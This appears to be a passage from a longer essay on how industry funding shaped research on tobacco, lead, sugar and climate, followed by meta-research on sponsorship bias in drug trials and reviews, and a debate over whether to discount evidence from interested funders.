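In December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to form the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to the 14th and PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee. On 4 January 1954 the industry announced it in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *TIRC Announced*, a summary drawing on papers from a Florida lawsuit, the advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at 43 million Americans. In it, the companies told readers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research into every aspect of smoking and health.

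The committee paid for very little research on that question. Its scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, testified in a 1960 court case that it had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved the smoke carcinogenic, although such a study could have tested whether it was. The committee sponsored no epidemiology either. In 1963 the industry's lawyers at Covington & Burling wrote that most of the research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory" (quoted by Tobacco Tactics). When researchers surveyed the scientists it had funded in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health, and the great majority believed that smoking caused serious disease.

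The grants were therefore mostly industrial distraction. A committee that never asks whether smoke causes cancer has few unwelcome results to hide, and it can truthfully advertise how much it spends on science.

The tobacco industry shared results selectively in its publicity. Besides sending a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, it produced a newsletter for physicians and researchers with headlines such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men", as the epidemiologist David Michaels recounts in *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. In September 1954, Goldstein (1954) wrote to the members of a trade group, offering free copies of a reprint called "Smoke Without Fear" for their whole sales force and calling it an essential selling tool.

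In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers on smoking and cancer and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman found several suspected carcinogens in the smoke of Camel cigarettes and wrote in 1956 that the company needed a way to remove them. In 1962 he reported that much of the department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or patentable material. Companies often keep patentable work secret, but that doesn't excuse withholding data on carcinogens after promising the public to investigate them.

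A chemist's opinion is not the same as a company's, and some executives may have believed what they told the public. An industry lawyer recalled that many officials in 1953 expected the cancer claims to be disproved. Kessler (2006), the federal judge who heard the US government's case against the companies, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, although the evidence kept growing and the companies recognised this internally. She placed the consensus in January 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a report on smoking. The report's main conclusions included a causal link between smoking and lung cancer in men, according to *Blowing Smoke* by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society.

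In 1954 a sincere person could have defended the industry's favourite claim, that there was no proof. By 1968 it was no longer a fair account of the science, but the industry's trade body, the Tobacco Institute, was still publishing it. But Kessler also found that the companies had falsely denied a link between smoking and disease in the 1950s, when their own documents recognised one. That denial went further than saying there was no proof, and it was already hard to reconcile with what Teague and Rodgman had written.

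### The laboratory in Germany

The clearest case of withheld results concerns secondhand smoke. The public health researcher Martin McKee told the National Academies workshop that Philip Morris bought a German testing laboratory in 1970 through a Swiss company, to hide its involvement. The laboratory needed Philip Morris's approval for its studies, but hardly anyone at the company knew of the connection.

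McKee and his colleagues found records of more than 800 studies, dated 1981 to 1989, of sidestream smoke, the smoke that comes off the lit end of a cigarette. Over 100 of the laboratory's unpublished animal studies showed that this smoke was often more toxic than what a smoker inhales. Only 16% of the laboratory's 53 publications mentioned tobacco or a related term, although tobacco companies commissioned more than 95% of its work. In 1990 Philip Morris was advised that the laboratory's work might no longer be safe from disclosure, and between then and 1998 the share of publications about tobacco rose to 63%.

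This is biased production, and readers of the published literature could not have corrected for it. The company also probably had no reason to discount the animal studies as spurious, since more than 100 of them pointed the same way.

Philip Morris and other companies also tried to change the standard by which epidemiologists judge evidence. According to McKee, the industry secretly paid epidemiologists, often without their knowledge, and persuaded them to accept a code of practice that discounted any relative risk below 2. Relative risk is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Studies of secondhand smoke and lung cancer at the time typically found a relative risk of about 1.3. If that figure is right, about 23% of the lung cancers among exposed people (0.3 ÷ 1.3) would not have happened without the smoke. The code would have led readers to dismiss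 such a finding however large the study.

Selective sharing is also easier when the effect is this weak. If half of people without lung cancer live with a smoker and the relative risk is 1.3, about one in six studies comparing 100 patients with 100 other people will find less exposure among the patients. Such misleading results are very rare for smoking itself, so the propaganda models fit secondhand smoke better than they fit smoking.

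The secondhand-smoke record also leaves more room for honest doubt. A writer for the magazine Reason objects that the associations with disease are weak and usually not statistically significant, that he and many others have doubted them in good faith, and that there is little evidence of bad faith by the companies. That evidence includes a 1980 review in which a Philip Morris scientist found "little to criticize" in a paper on damage to nonsmokers' airways. The review shows only that one scientist was persuaded. But outside sceptics formed their doubts without the unpublished animal studies that Philip Morris had. Those studies could not settle how many people the smoke killed, but they did bear on one of the industry's public arguments, that there was no biological evidence of harm.

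### Lead

The lead industry had much less competition from independent scientists. In the 1920s the Ethyl Corporation began selling tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops petrol engines from knocking. After several workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924, the US Surgeon General called a conference. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician whom the manufacturers had hired, argued there that they should stop selling the additive only if someone could show that it actually harmed the public. For about forty years, hardly anyone outside his laboratory had the money to do that research.

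Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont paid for that laboratory, and its agreements let sponsors comment on manuscripts before publication. Kehoe published a great deal, and his employment was publicly known. He measured how much lead people took in and excreted, and concluded that lead was a normal part of human life, that the body got rid of it, and that adults were safe below a threshold of about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. His evidence included lead found in the bodies of Mexican villagers who lived far from any cars.

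The villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, however, so Kehoe's comparison group had also been exposed to lead. His method understated contamination, and a larger sample of the same villagers would not have helped. This is close to industrial selection, except that the company did not need its favoured method to spread through the research community because it funded most of that community.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had calculated the age of the Earth and had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead because contamination kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. Kehoe refereed the paper. He thought Patterson's conclusions were naive but recommended publishing them so that others could refute them. In this he behaved better than the cigarette companies, and his recommendation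 is some evidence that he believed what he taught. Patterson's later measurements of Greenland ice showed lead levels rising steeply during the twentieth century, which was hard to reconcile with the view that most of the lead in people's bodies was natural.

Herbert Needleman then tested the claim that lead was harmless below Kehoe's threshold. In a study published in 1979, he measured lead in the baby teeth of schoolchildren near Boston who had no symptoms of poisoning. Those with the most lead scored four to five points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, and their teachers rated them as more distractible. Two psychologists who had served as expert witnesses for lead companies later accused him of scientific misconduct. A University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared him in 1992.

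Less is known about concealment in the lead case than in the tobacco case, and Kehoe's research programme depended on it less. His main results were public but wrong, and for decades almost nobody could have found the mistake.

### Sugar

The American sugar industry formed the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee began work. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director in 1954. Hockett could have taught the cigarette companies what the sugar companies had learned, but his move alone does not prove that he did.

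The best-known episode concerns heart disease. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz used the Sugar Research Foundation's letters to reconstruct how it paid three Harvard nutritionists $6,500, about $50,000 in 2016 money, to review the evidence on diet and the heart. The foundation set the review's aim, supplied articles to discuss and saw drafts. The nutritionists were harsher on studies that implicated sugar than on studies that implicated fat. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, concluded that cutting fat and cholesterol was the only change in diet needed to prevent coronary heart disease. They declared industry grants for their laboratory research but not the payment for the review.

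Paying for a review was efficient because the foundation did not have to run any trials. The authors could bias the review without leaving out any studies, by applying a stricter standard to one set than to the other. Doctors who read reviews to save time would have had no reason to check.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed this account in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018). They argue that the Harvard group, like many leading researchers, already believed that saturated fat was the main dietary cause of heart disease, and that it also took money from the dairy industry, whose interests this belief threatened. On this view, the scientists would have written the same thing without the foundation's money. Journals did not then expect authors to declare such payments, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* began requiring it in 1984.

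The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Funding researchers who already agree with the industry is called industrial selection, and it works without changing anyone's mind. Johns and Oppenheimer's evidence undermines the idea that the payment bought a conclusion, but it does not explain why the foundation also read drafts, or why readers were not told that it had paid for a review that favoured it.

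A less famous project is a stronger case of suppression. In 1968 the foundation began funding a rat study at the University of Birmingham. Kearns, Glantz and Dorie Apollonio reported in 2017 that early results suggested sugar raised blood fats through gut bacteria and might be linked to bladder cancer, and that the industry then ended the funding and never published the results. The Sugar Association, the industry's trade body, replied that the study was late and over budget and that the foundation was being reorganised. The letters do not rule this out. Even so, the industry could have published the early findings at little cost.

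Sugar companies also influenced research that they did not pay for. When the US dental research institute planned its programme against tooth decay around 1970, it worked with the industry and looked for ways to reduce the harm from sugar rather than ways to get people to eat less of it. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how, at the same time, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help it plan a less hazardous cigarette. Officials reasonably involved the companies because they needed their expertise and expected them to make the new product. As a result, public money went to the kind of remedy the companies preferred.

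### Fossil fuels

Exxon's research was good, and the company published much of it. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked every warming projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003 against the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, and the projections were about as skilful as those of independent academic and government scientists. The company's scientists also rejected the idea that an ice age was coming and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

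In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes analysed 187 ExxonMobil documents. They found that about 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the scientific articles acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but only 12% of the company's advertisements in the style of newspaper editorials did so, and 81% expressed doubt. In a 2000 advertisement headed "Unsettled Science", the company argued that gaps in knowledge left scientists unable to make reliable predictions.

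Exxon did not know in 2000 that its projections would turn out to be accurate, so a score calculated in 2023 cannot show that anybody lied. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation and says its understanding developed along with everyone else's. A fairer test is whether its advertisements matched the confidence of its own scientists at the time, and by that test the gap between 80% and 12% is damaging. Scientific papers and newspaper advertisements cover different subjects, which may explain part of the gap but not why most of the advertisements expressed doubt.

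Companies in the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobbying group, received similar advice. In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers wrote in a draft document for members that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was well established, and explained why the main sceptical theories were unconvincing. The coalition removed that explanation before circulating the document and continued to cast doubt on the science in public.

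Exxon published its best research in academic journals under its own name, where an attentive reader could have found the truth. But the company relied on advertisements and on outside groups that it funded, which reached far more people than its scientists did. Michaels similarly complains that fossil-fuel companies in general understood the problem accurately and paid others to call it controversial. None of the techniques in the simulations quite fits Exxon, which did not hide its best research, pick convenient scientists to do it or publish only the reassuring results.

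### Where "without fraud" stops being true

These programmes could be fraudulent without anyone inventing data. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit reviewed Kessler's ruling and held that a half-truth or misleading omission is fraud if someone intends it to make another person believe something false and act on that belief in a way that benefits the deceiver and harms that person. The law on mail fraud also covers accurate letters if they advance a fraudulent scheme.

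The propagandist in the simulations looks worse under this legal test. He never sends a false result, but he knows what he is leaving out, and a court could find that he had committed fraud if he stood to profit from customers who believed him. A company that funds a researcher because it trusts her method may not know of anything it is leaving out. Under the test, whether selective sharing is honest depends mostly on what the sharer knows about the results left out.

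The first line a programme can cross is concealing who paid. The sugar foundation and the Harvard reviewers broke no journal rule, but readers lacked a fact that would have changed how they read the review. Philip Morris went further by arranging to buy the laboratory through another company so that nobody would trace it to Philip Morris. In another case that McKee described, the Swedish scientist Ragnar Rylander denied having undisclosed links to the industry and sued two campaigners in Geneva for libel. He lost, and the court noted that he had altered his results at least once after conferring with Philip Morris. Research altered in this way is no longer sound, and no model of steering that assumes honest scientists covers it.

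Hiding results also breaks a promise if the company has said it would disclose them, as the tobacco companies did in 1954. *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009), a post on a law blog, quotes Kessler's finding that over about fifty years the companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, including scientific reports. Some of the destruction may have continued into the lawsuit. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million in 2004 because eleven senior executives and officers had violated its order to preserve documents.

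The third is to tell the public something that contradicts one's own findings. The tobacco companies did this about disease, and the courts treated it as fraud. The appeals court allowed judges to infer intent to defraud from a pattern of company research that pointed to one conclusion. Exxon's advertisements also raise the question of fraud, but no court has ruled that they were fraudulent. New York State sued ExxonMobil for misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and lost in 2019. The case did not decide whether the company had misled the public about the science.

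At trial, the tobacco companies' lawyers argued that the executives at the 1953 meeting had not meant to defraud anyone and that doubting the link in the 1960s was reasonable (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005, *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry*). Judge Kessler rejected most of these arguments after a trial of about nine months, and the appeals court upheld the companies' liability. But an earlier appeals ruling had prevented her from making the companies give up past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the sanctions she did impose as minor.

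### How much of the delay the research caused

The verdict against the tobacco companies does not show that their campaign worked. The appeals court stated that the fraud statutes punish the scheme and not its success, so the government never had to prove that any smoker believed the companies or that they delayed any law. Historians who study the same documents often go further. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) concludes that manufactured uncertainty undercut public health efforts and regulation, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes significant delays to the industry's disinformation. The documents are good evidence of what the companies were trying to do but weaker evidence of the result.

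Michaels credits Hill & Knowlton's campaign for DuPont, which made chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, with delaying regulation by several years. He cites a list of case histories that the firm gave to the beryllium industry when that industry faced regulation. The firm was looking for clients, so it had good reason to take credit for the delay.

The public's beliefs about smoking are better evidence of whether the industry's campaign worked. In January 1954, the month of the "Frank Statement", 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By 1999 the figure was 92%. In 1977, thirteen years after the Surgeon General's report, an expert told the US Federal Trade Commission that almost half of smokers had still not fully accepted that cigarettes were dangerous. A successful campaign would produce this pattern, but smokers also have their own reasons for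 wanting to believe that cigarettes are safe, and the polls don't distinguish the effect of these reasons from that of the advertising.

Britain and Canada are not clean controls for testing whether the tobacco industry's campaign delayed action against smoking in the United States, because tobacco companies had research bodies in both countries too. Their elected governments also hesitated to act, and they too faced pressure from businesses that were important to the economy in many constituencies.

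A campaign can delay public acceptance of a danger by more than it delays a law, because other obstacles may also be blocking the law. Suppose, using invented dates, that the American public accepted the danger of smoking in 1966 but would have accepted it in 1958 without the companies' campaign. Suppose also that legislators from tobacco states could block any law until 1965. If a law needs both public acceptance and an end to the legislators' opposition, it comes in 1966 with the campaign and in 1965 without it. The campaign would then have delayed public acceptance by eight years but the law by only one. If the legislators would have given way in 1959, the same campaign would have delayed the law by seven years. So even strong evidence that the companies misled the public does not establish how much the campaign delayed regulation. Weatherall and colleagues' worry that change would have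 been slow anyway is about the second obstacle, the legislators' opposition.

The calculation also assumes that the two obstacles were independent, and they probably were not. Legislators who wanted to protect tobacco farmers or donors could do so more easily while they could tell voters that scientists disagreed. If doubt helped keep the political obstacle in place, the campaign caused more of the delay than the calculation suggests. How much more depends on whether legislators would have found another excuse for inaction.

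The evidence that the paid sugar review had a large effect is weak. The American Heart Association had advised people at risk of heart disease to eat less saturated fat in 1961, six years before the review appeared, so the review cannot have started the concern about fat. Mark Hegsted, one of its three authors, later helped to shape the dietary goals that a US Senate committee published in 1977, which urged Americans to eat much less sugar as well as less fat. The review may have made doctors slower to suspect that sugar harms the heart, but it did not prevent official advice against eating too much of it.

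Of the four cases, fossil fuels had the most obstacles to action besides biased research. Reducing emissions is expensive, and each country benefits when others do it. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. The senators' stated objections concerned cost and fairness, and would have applied even if every voter had accepted the science. Doubt about the science may have made the vote easier, but the unanimous result suggests that removing the doubt would not have been enough to change the outcome.

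The lead programme has the strongest claim to have delayed policy through research alone. For decades, officials who wanted to know whether leaded petrol was safe had little to consult except Kehoe's work, whereas tobacco companies had to argue against a growing independent literature. Once Patterson and others produced independent measurements, the official position changed fairly quickly. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, eight years after Patterson's paper. By then there was another reason to remove lead, because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to meet new pollution limits. But converters only required petrol stations to stock an unleaded grade for new cars. To cut the lead in petrol for older cars, the agency needed evidence that it harmed people, and Kehoe's sponsors had been almost the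 only funders of such research.

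## How sponsored and independent studies differ

Lawsuits have made public the files of only a few companies. To find out how often funding from other companies coincides with results that suit them, researchers collect the studies of a product, sort them by who paid, and compare what share of each group favours it. Sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor's product more often than independent ones do. This is called the sponsorship effect.

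According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of comparisons of sponsored and independent studies since the mid-1990s, most of them on drugs. Drug trials suit such comparisons because most reports name their funder, and because trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to pool. Researchers usually measure the difference with a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies that favour the product divided by the share of other studies that do. A ratio of 1 means the two groups favour it equally often.

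### Drug and device trials

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They pooled 75 papers that each compared sponsored studies with others, covering more than 8,000 trials.

| What they compared | Risk ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
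|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If half of independent studies find that a drug works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of sponsored studies do. That is a moderate effect. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), summarising a talk by Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, states that sponsored studies are "about 30 times more likely" to report a significant benefit. This is evidently a slip for 30 per cent more likely. The range for harms is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

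The reviewers' search ended in 2015, but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, still relies on their ratio of 1.34 for conclusions. The 2012 edition of the review put the ratio for positive outcomes at 1.32.

Surgery is a partial exception. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a protocol for a study of abdominal surgery, lists 11 earlier studies of surgical research. Five found a sponsorship effect and six did not. More recently, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reported no relationship in 178 trials of hand surgery, but a sample of that size could easily miss an effect as large as Cochrane's. Even if half of the trials had been sponsored, and 64% of the sponsored trials had favourable results against 50% of the rest, a standard test would fail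 to detect the difference more than half the time.

### Reviews of the same evidence

Trials test different products, so a gap between sponsored and independent trials may reflect the products rather than the funding. Reviews of a single question give a cleaner comparison, because sponsored and independent reviewers can draw on much the same evidence.

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of whether secondhand smoke harms health. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, as did 10 of the other 75. Topic, year of publication and peer review did not account for the difference. Bero said in a talk that the industry's reviews were almost 90 times more likely to find the smoke harmless, but this is a ratio of odds, roughly 29 to 2 against 10 to 65. 94% of the industry's reviews and 13% of the others reached this conclusion, a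 ratio of seven.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) did the same for sugary drinks and weight gain, using 17 systematic reviews with 18 conclusions. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the reviews, and a third recorded the authors' ties to food companies. Reviews with such ties concluded that the evidence did not show a link in five of six cases, compared with two of 12 for the other reviews. The first rate is five times the second, but this ratio is uncertain, with a range from 1.3 to 19, because there were so few reviews. The one review with industry ties that did find a link received money from the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, had no reason to defend soda.

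Two reviews of sugary drinks and children's weight differed more in their conclusions than in their estimates. A 2008 review with ties to the American Beverage Association estimated that an extra serving raised children's body mass index by 0.03 (range −0.01 to 0.07) and described the association as near zero. A 2013 review without such ties estimated 0.06 (range 0.02 to 0.10) and concluded that the drinks promote weight gain. The two ranges overlap, although the later review had five more years of research to draw on.

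Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues consider whether the independent reviewers were the biased ones. They reply that a company wants to sell food, while a researcher wants, at worst, to advance a career. This argument is weak because a career can depend on finding harm. Their better argument is that the two largest and best trials in children supported a link between sugary drinks and weight gain.

### Antidepressants as registered and as published

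Neither kind of comparison includes unpublished studies. To count those, researchers need a list made before the results were known, and the FDA keeps one. A company that wants approval for a drug has to register its trials with the agency, specify in advance how it will analyse them, and report the results of that analysis.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

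| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), but only 51% of all the trials, published and unpublished, had been positive. The unpublished trials were nearly as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153.

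The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, in standard deviations. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's complete data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 by the FDA's analysis, so about 0.06 of the increase came from leaving trials out and the other 0.04 from how the articles reported the published trials. Fluoxetine (Prozac) shows the effect of reporting alone. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that all its trials were published, yet the FDA's data still gave an effect about 10% smaller than the published one.

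Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Journals are harder to blame for the 11 trials published as positive. In each, the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit, and the article highlighted a different result that was significant. Nine of the 11 articles left out the planned result.

The drugs did beat placebo, so selective sharing of results exaggerated a real benefit. The models predict this when a reader estimates the size of an effect from only the results that were shared.

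Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and companies published all 15 accurately. They also accurately published 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. New rules on registering trials probably helped, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have too. With only four drugs, one company can strongly affect the results, and five of the six unpublished trials were of a single drug, vilazodone.

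### Why the standard checks miss it

Reviewers judge a trial by a standard list of checks: whether chance decided who got the drug, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking what (blinding), whether the researchers followed up their patients, and whether they reported the outcomes they had planned. Cochrane found that sponsored studies did as well as others on these checks, and better on blinding, but still favoured the sponsor more often. Bero attributes the similar results on the checks to regulation.

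Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto infer that scientific misconduct is not the cause. That goes a little too far, because the checks depend largely on what researchers report about their own trials, and anyone who invented data could also falsely report good blinding. Still, the result means that nobody needs to assume fraud.

Checks for bias assess whether each trial answered its own question fairly. A trial can do that fully even when the question was easy or when other trials of the same drug went unpublished. The checks can also miss a fault they are meant to catch, because a reader who has only the published article cannot see that one outcome was swapped for another. Turner and colleagues could see this because they had the FDA's file.

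### Telling the explanations apart

At least five explanations fit a study that passes the checks and favours its sponsor. Different data would test each one.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The sponsor chose a weak comparison | Trials of the same drug against the same rival at the same dose, sorted by funder |
| The sponsor chose a convenient outcome | Protocols, to reveal switched outcomes, and trials that measure what matters to patients, to reveal a misleading surrogate |
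| Unfavourable trials went unpublished | A complete list of trials that companies registered before starting them |
| The sponsor chose sympathetic researchers | The same researchers' results from before the company funded them |
| The sponsor tested only promising products | The evidence on each product before its trial, and trials of the same two drugs by rival companies |

Companies choose what their drugs are compared with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo is often the right choice for testing whether a drug works at all, but it is easier to beat than the best existing treatment. A public funder who asks which of two drugs is better will therefore report fewer successes, even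 if all the research is done flawlessly.

Non-publication alone could produce an effect as large as Cochrane's. Suppose that half of all trials are favourable and that independent researchers publish everything. If companies publish all their favourable trials but withhold 43% of the others, about 64% of their published trials will be favourable, which gives a ratio of 1.27. The antidepressant companies left an even larger share of their unfavourable trials unpublished (61%). Such gaps may be deliberate. Bero described internal documents showing that the maker of gabapentin would publish results only if they showed a significant benefit, and seven of 19 sponsored trials of the drug for nerve pain were never published. Independent researchers also leave disappointing results unpublished, however, so the difference between the groups is smaller than the companies' non-publication rate suggests.

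Registries do not reveal when a company has picked researchers for their methods, because those researchers publish everything, but their earlier work would. If their results already favored the company before it paid them, the company selected them. If their results changed afterwards, the money or the company's involvement probably caused the change. Morganroth fits the first pattern, because he recommended the same methods for judging heart drugs before and after he worked with industry.

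Sponsored trials may succeed more often because companies test more promising drugs, and this explanation deserves more weight than critics of industry usually give it. A large trial is expensive, and a company normally pays for one only after smaller studies have gone well. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that an ineffective drug works. If 70% of the drugs that companies test work, about 64% of their trials will succeed. If public funders test less certain drugs, of which 55% work, about 51% of their trials will succeed. The ratio is 1.26, almost exactly Cochrane's figure, even though nobody in this example has hidden or distorted any results.

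Companies' foresight cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the FDA's complete file, 51% of the antidepressant makers' trials succeeded, even though the drugs all went on to win approval. Foresight may explain that rate, but not the 94% success rate in the published literature. It also cannot explain why sponsored studies' conclusions agree less often with their own results, or why authors with tobacco money interpreted the literature on secondhand smoke so differently from everyone else.

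*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study of 206 papers on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the intervention studies, none of the 16 funded entirely by industry was unfavourable, compared with 7 of the other 19. Companies don't screen milk for promising health effects before selling it, but a dairy company can still choose which questions to fund. It might pay for research on milk and bones and leave research on milk and the heart to others.

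Comparing trials of the same two rival drugs, some funded by each maker, would best show whether sponsorship biases results or companies just fund trials of drugs they correctly expect to win. If each company's trials favour its own drug, the companies cannot both have picked the better one, so something in the design, analysis or publication of the trials must favour the sponsor. If the same drug wins whoever pays, the better explanation would be that companies can predict which drug is better.

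Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto argue that simulations are needed because comparisons of sponsored and independent studies cannot uncover the mechanism behind their differences, and individual cases are too specific to generalise from. This is reasonable for industrial selection. But the FDA's files on real trials revealed two mechanisms for a whole class of drugs.

### When the comparison finds nothing

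Comparing sponsored studies with independent ones requires independent studies, and sometimes there are none. Bero pointed out that the method fails when a company has paid for all the research on its own drug. Research on lead came close to this for decades, when Robert Kehoe's industry-funded laboratory had hardly any competitors.

Comparing sponsored and independent studies requires knowing which are which. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* examined 500 studies of meat and health. Of these, 78 declared a tie to the meat industry, and for another 99 the reviewers could not tell whether there was one. Hidden ties make the measured effect of sponsorship smaller. Suppose 80% of sponsored studies and 40% of independent ones favour a product, so the true ratio is 2. If a quarter of the studies classed as independent had hidden sponsors, 50%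 of that group would favour the product and the measured ratio would drop to 1.6.

Comparing sponsored and independent studies is least useful when a company has already persuaded a whole field. Once cardiologists without industry money also judged heart drugs by how well they suppressed irregular heartbeats, their studies would have agreed with the sponsored ones. The sponsorship effect would then have looked small, even though both groups were using a misleading measure.

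## Whether to discount evidence from an interested source

Company-funded studies tend to favour the company's product, even when they pass the standard checks for bias. Experts disagree about whether readers should therefore trust these studies less. Some say readers should judge the study itself and ignore who funded it. Others say that funding distorts results much as a faulty instrument does, and that readers should correct for it.

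### The case for ignoring the funder

*Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies* (Conrad and Becker, 2010) proposes ten criteria for judging a study, regardless of who funded it. Conrad is a lawyer, and Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical manufacturers' trade association. Their criteria include whether the lead researcher had a legal right to publish without the sponsor's approval, whether the data are public, and whether a public registry listed the study in advance. They left out industry funding because they thought counting it against a study would be "antithetical to science". In their view, learning that a company paid for a study should only prompt a reader to apply the criteria.

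They also had a practical reason. Manufacturers do most of the safety testing of chemicals, often because the law requires it. If the public distrusts all of that work, more testing will never increase confidence. Replying to critics in *Chemical Safety Studies* (2011), they added that somebody always pays for research, and that governments and environmental groups can influence results too.

This position rests on the sound principle that an argument shouldn't be rejected because of who makes it, since anyone can check its steps. Conrad and Becker's own argument should be judged that way, whatever Becker's employer stood to gain. But readers can't check a report of a study in the same way. They have to trust that the researchers did what they describe, and that the study would still have been reported if it had come out differently.

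Conrad and Becker's claim that experts were converging on their criteria summarises five documents. In *Conrad and Becker's "10 Criteria" Fall Short of Addressing Conflicts of Interest*, Sutton, Woodruff and colleagues (2011) found that industry had directly funded two of the five. The other three recognised funding as a source of bias. One advised government agencies to consider who funded a study when they review how the researchers framed and interpreted it. Conrad and Becker answered that this fits their idea of funding as a prompt for scrutiny. The advice does fit that idea, but it leaves open what to believe if doubts remain after the scrutiny.

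Doubts about evidence from an interested source usually remain. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) cites a trial of remdesivir, a COVID-19 treatment, in which the manufacturer's employees joined discussions of the protocol. A reader judging that trial would have to decide whether the researchers were right to stop it early and to change its main outcome partway through. Nobody has the time or expertise to make such judgments for thousands of papers.

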